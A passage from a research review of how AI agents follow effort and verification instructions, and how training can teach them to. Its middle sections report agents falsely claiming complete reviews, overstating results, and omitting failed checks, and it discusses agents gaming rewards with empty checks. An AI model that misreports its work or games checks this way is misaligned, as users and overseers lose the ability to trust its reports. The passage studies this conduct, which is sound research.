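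Guessing would usually get at least one of the 15 right, so failing on all of them is worse than expected by chance. The raters seem to have been reluctant to believe any agent, so the result reflects their bias as well as a lack of evidence in the text. Six language models that judged the same items were right 40 to 53 percent of the time on average, and 60 percent at best. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33 percent, so the text contained some information about what the agents had done.

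Shin's second theorem is supposed to rule out reliable detection from text by any reader, human or machine. Let B be 1 if the agent complied and 0 if it did not, and let Y be its text. The residual is

D = B − E[B | Y],

where E[B | Y] is the probability of compliance given the text. According to the theorem, no judgement based on Y alone can contain any information about D. But D is by definition the part of the behaviour that the text doesn't predict. The theorem puts no limit on how much the text does predict.

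Suppose that among agents whose reports quote a detail from every file, 80 percent opened the files individually, and that among the other agents only 20 percent did. A reader who believes the first group and doubts the second will be right 80 percent of the time. The theorem is only about the exceptions in each group, which the reader can't identify.

The proof also assumes that D is statistically independent of the text. That assumption fails in this example, where D is 0.2 or −0.8 for reports that quote details and 0.8 or −0.2 for the rest. When compliance is yes-or-no, the assumption holds only if the text gives no evidence of whether the agent complied or shows it with certainty, so the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion.

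Shin's advice to keep tool logs and check them doesn't depend on the theorem. A program that scored the logs matched human reference labels at least 95 percent of the time.

### False claims of complete work

Newer models also claim to have done work they skipped. Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models from 2026 five review jobs, such as assessing the security of a billing service or vetting 240 mathematical proofs. The prompts asked the agent to state how it had scoped its review. A file counted as opened if even one line found only in that file reached the agent, directly or through a subagent (a second agent it had assigned part of the work). Each job's files all fitted in the model's context window.

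The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The table shows the outcomes of 100 runs each for seven of the proprietary models.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
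|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |

In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 program files and wrote that it had read them all, "not a sample". In one run, GPT-5.6-terra made no false statements. It said it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had not opened 85 of them. But in another run, Opus 5 reported how many proofs it had read line by line and identified 113 unread ones as the main gap in its review.

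An agent that leaves files unopened may still be following its instructions. The agents were asked for a review and a one-page brief, and a careful reviewer might search a large project for known problems instead of reading every line. But a false statement about what the agent read is still a fault, because the user relies on it when deciding whether to look further. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a complete review, it missed 58.2 percent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 percent in runs where it opened every file. In runs where the agent admitted a gap, it missed more, 76.8 percent, but the user had a warning.

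Smyth and colleagues then tested an instruction about how to work. Six models ran on the same jobs, 600 times when told to use subagents and 600 times when told not to. The models complied in every run. The instruction to delegate raised the share of distinct lines read from 67.0 to 87.3 percent and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9 to 69.6 percent. This is clear evidence that telling an agent how to work can increase the work it does and improve the result.

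The researchers conclude that delegation did not make the reports more honest, because the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent. But the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. The share of all runs with a misleading report, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to order delegation, fell from 46 to about 31 percent.

### Where false reports are common

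The jobs in that benchmark were long and tedious by design, and agents do better on short ones. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps that the experiment could check. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small repositories in which a shortcut would look like a finished job. Most configurations had no runs out of 12 in which they both took the shortcut and reported success, and the worst two had two such runs each. An agent saves little work by pretending to have run a test suite, which takes a single command, and much more by pretending to have opened 240 proofs.

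Evidence from ordinary use falls between these results. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports, each from a different real programming session, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2 percent of them.

To find out what kinds of claims these were, the researchers studied 339 others that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. In 69.3 percent, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. It had misreported its actions in only 3.8 percent and the outcome of a check in 6.2 percent. These shares probably understate false claims about procedure, because users would challenge such claims far less often. A user notices when a program still crashes but seldom notices when an agent has skipped a file.

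Many of the overstated claims followed a real check that tested too little. One agent rebuilt a plugin, tested it with a stand-in for its host program, and told the user that it should start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. Another agent ran a code formatter but kept only the line of output that gave the number of files checked. It reported "All clean", but a later check found an error.

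A false report may be dishonest or mistaken. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports that all tests passed although the log shows a failure. If the agent noted the failed test in its reasoning just before the report, that is evidence that it misrepresented what it believed. If the reasoning is missing or doesn't mention the result, the agent may have misread the output, and we can't tell whether it was dishonest. In their studies, Smyth, Yang and their colleagues measure whether reports are accurate and make no claims about intent.

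The companies that build these models acknowledge the problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the model's misaligned behaviours in coding work. Anthropic warns in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. This supports the general idea behind Shin's first theorem, but it describes one model's training and doesn't establish a law. Smyth and colleagues did not vary how the models were trained, so the benchmark can't show whether the same cause explains its results.

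Another model can catch many false claims in a report if it has the trace. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim for the kinds of error they had found, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version of the code. It caught 87.0 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 59.7 percent when it had the same trace but was asked only whether the report contained any unfaithful claims, so most of the improvement came from telling it what to look for.

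### What accurate reports leave out

An agent's report can be true and still leave out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' summaries with their logs in 5,851 real sessions and found that a summary referred to about one action in eleven. Summaries were generally no closer to the agent's stated plan than to its actual actions, but the further an agent departed from its plan, the closer its summary was to the plan. Users who prescribe a procedure may therefore get the least reliable summaries from the agents that stray furthest from it.

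Omissions are harder to judge than false statements because a report is meant to be shorter than the log. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reader could recover from an agent's report. Agents worked on 37 software bugs in four stages: investigating, writing a fix, running tests and reporting the results, and assessing the remaining risk. A model extracted facts from each log, such as failed attempts and open risks, and turned them into 4,799 questions in total. A fresh copy of the model then answered the questions using different parts of the record.

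| Source of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full trace | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, when asked | 93.6% |

At the end of the 30 runs in which agents fixed the bug, the gap between their reports and the trace was still 34.8 percentage points, even though they had just assessed the remaining risks. In one of these runs, on the Django web framework, the agent found that its change could cause a server error for some users after a password change, but it did not report when this would happen.

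In another case, an agent working on the testing tool pytest wanted to run the tests on the original code for comparison. Its command removed the agent's changes and then crashed before any test ran. The agent restored its changes and repeated the comparison successfully, and it reported only the successful attempt. That would satisfy many users, but someone studying how the agent spent its effort would miss the failed check and the repair.

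Often the agent mentioned an event in its report but gave too little detail to answer the question. Two people examined a sample and put more than half of the missing information in this category. In one report, the agent said that it had used a fake database program for testing but did not identify the two scripts it had written or say what each one tested, so a user could not judge whether the check was a good one.

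The 40.7-point gap is partly a product of the method. A model that had seen the trace wrote the questions, so they may favour details that no supervisor needs, such as script names. To test this, Xu and colleagues had two models pick out the questions relevant to supervising the work. On the questions both picked, the gap was 36.1 points, so trivial details explain only a small part of it. A second set of questions, written and graded by a different model, gave a gap of 39.8 points. The 37 bugs were not a random sample and included few of the hardest ones.

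Reports can improve without getting much longer. When a model with access to the full trace rewrote them at about the same length, the share of questions that readers answered correctly rose by about eight percentage points. Users can also ask the agent directly. When asked the same questions, the agents answered 93.6 percent correctly. But users have to know what to ask, and these questions were about the state of the work. An agent might answer less reliably about a step it promised to do but skipped.

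## Training agents to keep to effort instructions

Developers can train agents to follow effort instructions, rather than only finding violations in the logs after the work is done. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. An experiment from October 2026 shows that this can work for upper limits on steps, tool calls and tokens. Training an agent to verify more when instructed is harder, because the score has to distinguish useful checks from useless ones.

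### How developers build effort levels

Training a model to reason to a requested length goes back to *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025). Each prompt specified a number of tokens, and a correct answer received less reward the further the reasoning length was from that number. This gives users precise control, but they have to guess in advance how many tokens a question needs. With an effort level, the user picks a rough amount and the model works out what that means for the task.

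In OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, a keyword in the system prompt sets reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and the models learned in training how long to reason at each level.

With Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025, the software can instead cut the reasoning short at a limit set by the user. It inserts a sentence telling the model to answer now, and the model answers from whatever it has worked out so far. According to the Qwen3 technical report, the model could answer from unfinished reasoning without being specifically trained to. The model doesn't have to pace itself, so the limit is closer to a cap enforced by the software than to an instruction.

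Other developers train a separate version of the model for each effort level and then combine them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three effort modes, each with its own specialist. The specialists were trained with different length penalties and different limits on how much text they could process, so they learned to reason at different lengths. Lamb and colleagues describe a similar method for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, in which each effort level had its own expert. An expert's reward dropped sharply once a run exceeded a token budget, and a single model then learned to imitate all the experts. Kimi (2026) announced at launch that maximum effort was the default and that the low and high modes would follow later.

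A developer can also put effort on a continuous scale by charging the model for each token and lowering the price as effort rises. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a price that falls exponentially. Such a price can be written as

price per token at effort x = k₀ · e^(−(x − x₀)/τ),

where x₀ is the lowest effort, k₀ is the price there, and τ determines how quickly the price falls.

Suppose the penalty per token halves with each step up the effort scale, and the benefit of one more token halves with every 2,000 tokens the model has already used. The model does best to keep reasoning until the benefit has fallen to the penalty, so each step up adds 2,000 tokens. On an easier question, where the benefit halves every 200 tokens, each step adds only 200. The developers derive the same kind of linear relation between effort and length, but treat it as an approximation. For example, the effort level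 may change how the model approaches a problem, and agent runs differ in their number of turns. The total penalty is also capped, and once a run reaches the cap, further tokens add no penalty.

Training with a smaller penalty per token at higher effort settings may help explain why models use more tokens at those settings, even on tasks they can solve at the lowest. When the penalty is small enough, a model can increase its expected reward by rechecking an answer that is almost certainly right.

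Inkling, an open-weight model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has a continuous scale too. The AI researcher Raschka reports in *inkling architecture benchmark notes* that the model receives its effort level in a system message, and that training applied a penalty per token. According to Thinking Machines Lab's documentation, *Thinking effort*, the setting accepts any value from 0 up to but not including 1. Among the named levels, low is 0.3, medium is 0.6, high is 0.9 and xhigh is 0.99.

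According to the documentation, a larger value doesn't guarantee a longer or more accurate response, which fits the reversals between effort levels that Sun and colleagues found.

Some developers penalize tool calls during training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, lists a tool-call penalty for training in knowledge work, tool use and search. For tool use and search, the penalty applies only to correct runs, so an agent can't raise its score by giving up early on a task it is going to fail. For knowledge work, it applies to every run. If a penalty like this stays the same whatever the user asks for, it teaches an agent to make fewer tool calls but gives it no reason to adjust the number when asked.

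These penalties depend on how much the model does, not on how it divides the work. An agent trained this way may well verify more at a higher effort level, as Sun and colleagues found, but only because checking is one way it uses extra tokens.

### Training one agent for many budgets

Lamb and colleagues tested whether training can teach an agent to keep to a number in its prompt. They trained two small open models, the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, mainly on AppWorld, a benchmark in which the agent handles requests by writing Python code that operates simulated apps such as Spotify and Venmo.

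Each run had a budget of steps, API calls or tokens, and the researchers trained a separate agent for each. The harness showed the agent its total budget at the start and its remaining budget after every turn. An agent that exceeded its budget could usually keep going, and the harness showed it by how much it was over.

During training, each run was randomly assigned one of six budgets, regardless of the task. For the 9B model, the budgets were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29 steps. These were based on how many steps an agent trained only for success normally used. That agent used more than 10 steps in about 99 percent of its runs, and 29 or fewer in about 90 percent.

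Before this training, the 9B model solved 37 percent of the tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the 4B model solved 19 percent. The 9B model stayed within a token budget in fewer than half of its runs, regardless of the budget's size.

The most informative comparison is with an agent that had the same training and budget messages but was rewarded only for solving the task. It solved more tasks within budget than the untrained model, but it spent about the same amount whatever its budget was, and often overspent. Agents trained with the better budget-based rewards overspent less than this agent and solved more tasks within budget. Those with step or token budgets also generally spent more when their budgets were larger.

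This comes close to testing Shin's explanation of the compliance gap, and the result supports the explanation for ceilings. An agent that gets no reward for keeping to a budget mostly doesn't learn to do so, even if every prompt states one.

The training also changed how often agents combined API calls. The prompt for step budgets included advice to make several calls in one step, because each step counts once against the budget however many calls it contains. With a budget of 15 steps, the untrained 9B model made 1.45 calls per step and the agent trained only on success made 1.03, so ordinary training had apparently weakened the habit of combining calls. Agents trained with three of the budget-based rewards combined more calls when steps were scarce, making about 1.9 per step with a budget of 10 steps and between 1.5 and 1.6 with a budget of 32. These averages include only runs that stayed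 within budget, so they may partly reflect which tasks each agent could finish in time.

When the budget was set in API calls, combining calls did not reduce the amount used. Agents with this kind of budget made many more calls on hard tasks than on easy ones, but the size of the budget had little effect on how many they made. Even good training may therefore teach an agent to respond more to one kind of budget than to another.

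The researchers also trained agents on BabyAI, a text game in which the agent moves around a grid and handles objects. One agent had seven turns to open two doors. It estimated that it needed at most five, sent the seven moves to the second door as a single turn, and finished in four turns. Combining moves saves turns, but the agent has fewer chances to notice a mistake because it sees nothing until all the moves are complete.

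### What each reward teaches

Lamb and colleagues compared ten budget-based rewards. For each budget, they found the reward that led to the highest within-budget success and calculated how far each of the others fell short. The table gives the average shortfall over both model sizes, both benchmarks and all budget types. "Task reward" is 1 for solving the task and 0 for failing.

| Reward | What a run earns | Average shortfall (points) |
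|---|---|---|
| Dual | Task reward, minus one penalty for any overrun and another that grows with its size | 2.9 |
| Gate | 1 for a success within budget, otherwise 0 | 3.3 |
| Linear-Cost | Task reward, minus a charge that grows from the first action | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | Task reward, minus a smooth penalty that starts at the limit | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid | Task reward, minus a smooth penalty that starts before the limit | 4.3 |
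| Exp-Mag | For a success, 1 within budget and less the larger the overrun; 0 for a failure | 4.3 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 for a success within budget, −1 for any overrun, otherwise 0 | 6.0 |
| Rate | Task reward, minus a penalty that rises if runs often exceed that budget | 7.5 |
| Trunc | Task reward at the point where the harness stops the run | 7.6 |
| Linear-Mag | Task reward, minus a penalty proportional to the overrun | 14.0 |

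Agents trained with Gate-Neg, which adapts the penalty used for Kimi K3, generally had the highest natural compliance, but they solved fewer tasks within budget than agents trained with Gate.

Suppose an agent with a budget of 20 steps attempts the same task three times. It solves the task in 18 steps, solves it in 24, and fails after 15. The training method subtracts the average reward of the three runs from each run's reward. Training then makes a run's actions more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. The table shows each reward followed by the result of the subtraction.

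| Reward | Solved in 18 | Solved in 24 | Failed after 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 1 → +0.33 | 1 → +0.33 | 0 → −0.67 |
| Gate | 1 → +0.67 | 0 → −0.33 | 0 → −0.33 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 → +1.00 | −1 → −1.00 | 0 → 0.00 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 → +0.40 | 0.80 → +0.20 | 0 → −0.60 |

If the reward depends only on success, the agent learns as much from the 24-step run as from the 18-step run, so the budget has no influence. Gate discourages the late success and the early failure equally. Gate-Neg discourages the late success three times as strongly as Gate does, but doesn't discourage the early failure.

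The difference is greater when no run succeeds within the budget, as would happen with only the last two runs, the success in 24 steps and the failure after 15. Gate gives both a reward of 0, so the agent learns nothing. Gate-Neg gives the success −1 and the failure 0, which become −0.5 and +0.5 once the average is subtracted, so training encourages the agent to act as it did in the failed run. Sigmoid-Gate gives the success 0.80 and the failure 0, which become +0.40 and −0.40, so the agent learns to solve the task first, even if it takes too long.

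The same incentive exists near the end of a run. Suppose the agent is almost out of steps and has a probability p of finishing in time. If it continues and doesn't finish, it will overrun. Giving up now pays 0 under both rewards. Continuing is worth p on average under Gate, so it is always worth trying. Under Gate-Neg, it is worth

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1,

which is positive only if p is above one half. An agent with a 40 percent chance of finishing does better to give up, unless it can keep working and still stop just before the limit. The researchers likewise suspect that the strong penalty makes agents hesitant near the limit.

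The better reward therefore depends on how much an overrun matters to the user. If the harness will stop the agent at the limit anyway, a late success is worth the same as a failure, which is how Gate scores it. If nothing will stop the agent and an overrun matters a lot, Gate-Neg is more suitable. The researchers warn that none of their agents complied perfectly, so a strict limit still needs a harness that enforces it.

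Gate also did better than Trunc, although both reward only success within the budget. With Trunc, the harness stopped every training run at the limit, so the agent never practised acting beyond it. With Gate, the run continued past the limit but received no reward, and if another run in the group had succeeded in time, training discouraged the actions that led to the overrun. Trunc uses less compute because it doesn't generate the extra steps.

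Dual adjusts its overrun penalties during training, with a target of at most 5 percent of runs exceeding each budget. The penalty for exceeding a given budget rises when more than 5 percent of runs do so and falls when fewer do. The penalty is capped so that a late success never earns less than a failure within the budget, which avoids the incentive to give up that Gate-Neg creates.

The order of the rewards, including which one is best, is uncertain because most had only one training run per setting. When the researchers repeated the training for Linear-Mag, results at some budgets differed by about ten points between runs, which is more than the difference between the first and ninth rewards in the table. Linear-Mag still generally did worse than Sigmoid-Gate at tight and medium budgets in the repeated runs.

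### Training on examples

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples of the desired behaviour. Two studies from earlier sections tried supervised fine-tuning on a small scale.

Kwon and colleagues, who had found that open models seldom follow instructions about their reasoning, fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B. They first collected the model's own reasoning on other questions, then edited it to follow the instructions. They used simple rules to change text to capitals, remove commas, add a disclaimer or produce JSON. They had GPT-4o rewrite the reasoning for instructions about language or word limits, then cut off any text still over the limit. About 95 percent of the edited examples followed their instructions, but only 72 percent of those with a word limit did.

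After training on 238 examples, the model followed the instruction in 27 percent of cases, up from 11 percent. When told to reason in capitals, it complied 35 percent of the time, up from 0. The model got worse on only one of the six kinds of instruction, the word limit, which is also the only one about effort.

The researchers then extended the training to all 953 examples. Compliance with the word limit rose to 38 percent, higher than before any training, and overall compliance reached 44 percent. But the share of correct answers fell to 68 percent, from 77 percent before training and 73 percent after the shorter training. Kwon and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting, because the training questions differed from the test questions.

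The way the training examples were made may also have contributed. A person who reasons within 80 words decides early what to leave out, and reasoning shortened afterwards doesn't show those decisions. If the shortened reasoning ends abruptly, the model is also trained on an answer that doesn't follow from it. The experiment can't separate this effect from overfitting. It also tested only the six kinds of instruction used in training, so it provides no evidence that the model would follow a new kind.

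Shin ran a 24-session pilot on two small models from the Llama and Mistral families. After fine-tuning, the models chose the prescribed tool more often, a large difference (1.45 standard deviations), but they were no better at completing the whole procedure.

Shin thinks this is because the models' earlier training had rewarded only text. A simpler explanation is that choosing the right tool is a single decision, which a model can copy from an example, while working through a long list of files means repeating that decision and tracking what remains. Small models may be unable to do that whatever their training rewarded. The pilot had too few sessions to distinguish between these explanations.

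### What an instruction to verify more would need

Training an agent to keep to a budget doesn't ensure that it follows the other instructions in the same prompt. The AppWorld prompt from Lamb and colleagues also told the agent to look for data it might have missed and to verify every aspect of the task before finishing. The reward depended only on success and spending, so an agent with a tight budget could get a higher reward by skipping those checks whenever its work was probably already right.

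To train an agent to verify more when asked, developers have to base the reward on the trace, because the final product doesn't show how much the agent checked. The simplest such reward adds a bonus for each verification step, but agents could earn it with checks that wouldn't catch errors. Luu's agents already wrote many tests that wrong code could pass, and a bonus for the number of tests would have encouraged them to write more of them.

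A better reward would depend on what the checks can detect. A developer could prepare ten versions of the program, each with a different planted bug, and run the agent's tests on all of them. The table compares the two rewards on four imaginary runs in which a user told the agent to verify more. The first reward is 1 for a correct solution plus up to 0.5 for the number of checks, reaching the full 0.5 at 12 checks. The second is 0 for a wrong solution. For a correct one, it is 0.5 plus up to 0.5 for the share of planted bugs that the checks catch. Each reward is followed by its difference from the group's average, as before.

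| Run | Checks | Bugs caught | Reward for number of checks | Reward for bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, few checks | 2 | 6 of 10 | 1.08 → +0.08 | 0.80 → +0.16 |
| Correct, many empty checks | 12 | 6 of 10 | 1.50 → +0.50 | 0.80 → +0.16 |
| Correct, well-chosen checks | 5 | 9 of 10 | 1.21 → +0.21 | 0.95 → +0.31 |
| Wrong, well-chosen checks | 5 | 9 of 10 | 0.21 → −0.79 | 0.00 → −0.64 |

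The agent mainly learns to add empty checks under the first reward and to choose checks well under the second. The second reward still gives the first two runs the same score, although one did ten pointless checks. A small penalty per step would make their scores differ.

This method requires tests that can run on code the agent didn't write, so every version of the program must have the same interface. The planted bugs also have to resemble real ones. In Luu's experiment, agents often wrote tests that shared the misunderstanding behind their own bug, and a randomly planted bug may be easier to catch than a bug like this. Training could supply more realistic bugs, since it produces several attempts at each task and some are wrong. A developer could check whether one attempt's tests catch the mistakes in another.

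Much of an agent's verification, such as rereading a document or comparing a design with a screenshot, isn't a test that someone can rerun. A model would have to judge from the trace whether such a check was useful, and agents may learn to produce traces that the model rates highly even when the check wasn't useful. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling's written answers with a grader that used a checklist of what a good answer should contain. The lab reports that models can exploit such a checklist by including many facts that might match its items, so it also used a second grader that searched the web to verify each claim and penalised those that didn't hold up.

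For agents, the equivalent would be a grader that looks for evidence of each check in the tool log instead of relying on what the agent writes.

The instructions also have to vary. If every training prompt told the agent to verify more, the agent could earn the reward by always verifying more, and it would then do so even for a user who wanted a quick draft. Agents similarly keep to a learned workflow whatever plan they are given. Lamb and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing the budget independently of the task, so an agent could do well only by paying attention to the budget. They also compared each run only with others that had the same task and budget, so that runs would not look worse just because their budget was tight.

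An experiment on verification could follow the same design. Some prompts would ask for more checking, some for less, and some wouldn't mention it. The agent would be rewarded for catching planted bugs only when the prompt asked for more checking. When the prompt asked for less, each check would lower the reward, and when it didn't mention checking, the reward would depend only on the result and the total effort used. If the developer rewarded checks under every prompt, the agent would again learn a habit, in this case checking regardless of the instructions.

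Thinking Machines Lab did something similar with hedging in Inkling's answers. Some training prompts encouraged it and others forbade it, so that the model would learn to do what the user preferred. The company also trained Inkling in several harnesses and randomly varied the tools and their descriptions, to make it less dependent on any one of them. Randomly varying the wording of verification instructions would probably be just as useful, given how differently models responded to small changes of wording in Nakayashiki's experiment.

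"Put safety checks first" is harder still to turn into a reward. The developer would have to decide what "first" means before choosing what to reward. A program could easily measure from the trace how early the first safety check occurred, but an agent could earn a reward based on that timing with one quick scan. Rewarding a safer product wouldn't necessarily train the agent to run checks either. In the experiment on teams by Srinivasan and colleagues, a safety specification made the product safer without any increase in testing.

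Developers have a reason to prefer simpler rewards, because users can rarely tell the difference. Sun and colleagues compare reasoning effort to what economists call a credence good, such as a car repair, where the buyer can't judge even afterwards whether all the work was necessary. Similarly, a user who pays for extra verification and gets a correct result doesn't know whether the checks helped.

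### How far the training carries over

A user's instruction will seldom match one from training exactly, so a trained model also has to obey in new situations. The results from Lamb and colleagues are encouraging for small changes. Their agents kept to step and API-call budgets smaller or larger than any in training. They also did better than the untrained models on a harder set of AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps. For the 9B model, within-budget success kept rising as budgets grew beyond the largest one used in training.

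Without further training, the step-budget agents also did better on ASTRA, a benchmark of 3,116 personal-assistant tasks involving email, calendars and messages. Their budgets ranged from 2 to 14 steps, and many were below 10, the smallest budget used in training. But the researchers had adapted ASTRA to use the same Python interface and nearly the same prompt as AppWorld, which made the transfer easier.

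Each agent was tested only on the one resource it was trained on, so the results don't show whether an agent that has learned to save steps would also save tokens, or whether it could manage both at once. The budget also stayed fixed throughout each run, whereas a real user may change it halfway. An even larger question is whether training on ceilings would make an agent better at following a floor or an instruction to verify more.

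Research on other kinds of training gives mixed evidence. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried to reduce misbehaviour in older Claude models. Training a model on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Other training carried over much further. A model trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost stopped misbehaving in a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Training on documents that explained how Claude should act and why also helped.

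If effort instructions work in the same way, rewarding an agent on a thousand variations of "verify more" might teach it less than examples that explain when a check is worth the effort. But behaving ethically and allocating effort may not have much in common. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

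To measure directly whether an agent learns to follow effort instructions in general, a developer could leave some kinds of instruction out of training and test the agent on them. For example, the developer could train an agent on step budgets and on requests for more or fewer tests, then tell it to reread its sources before answering. If it rereads them more often than an otherwise identical agent trained only for task success, it has learned something about following effort instructions in general.
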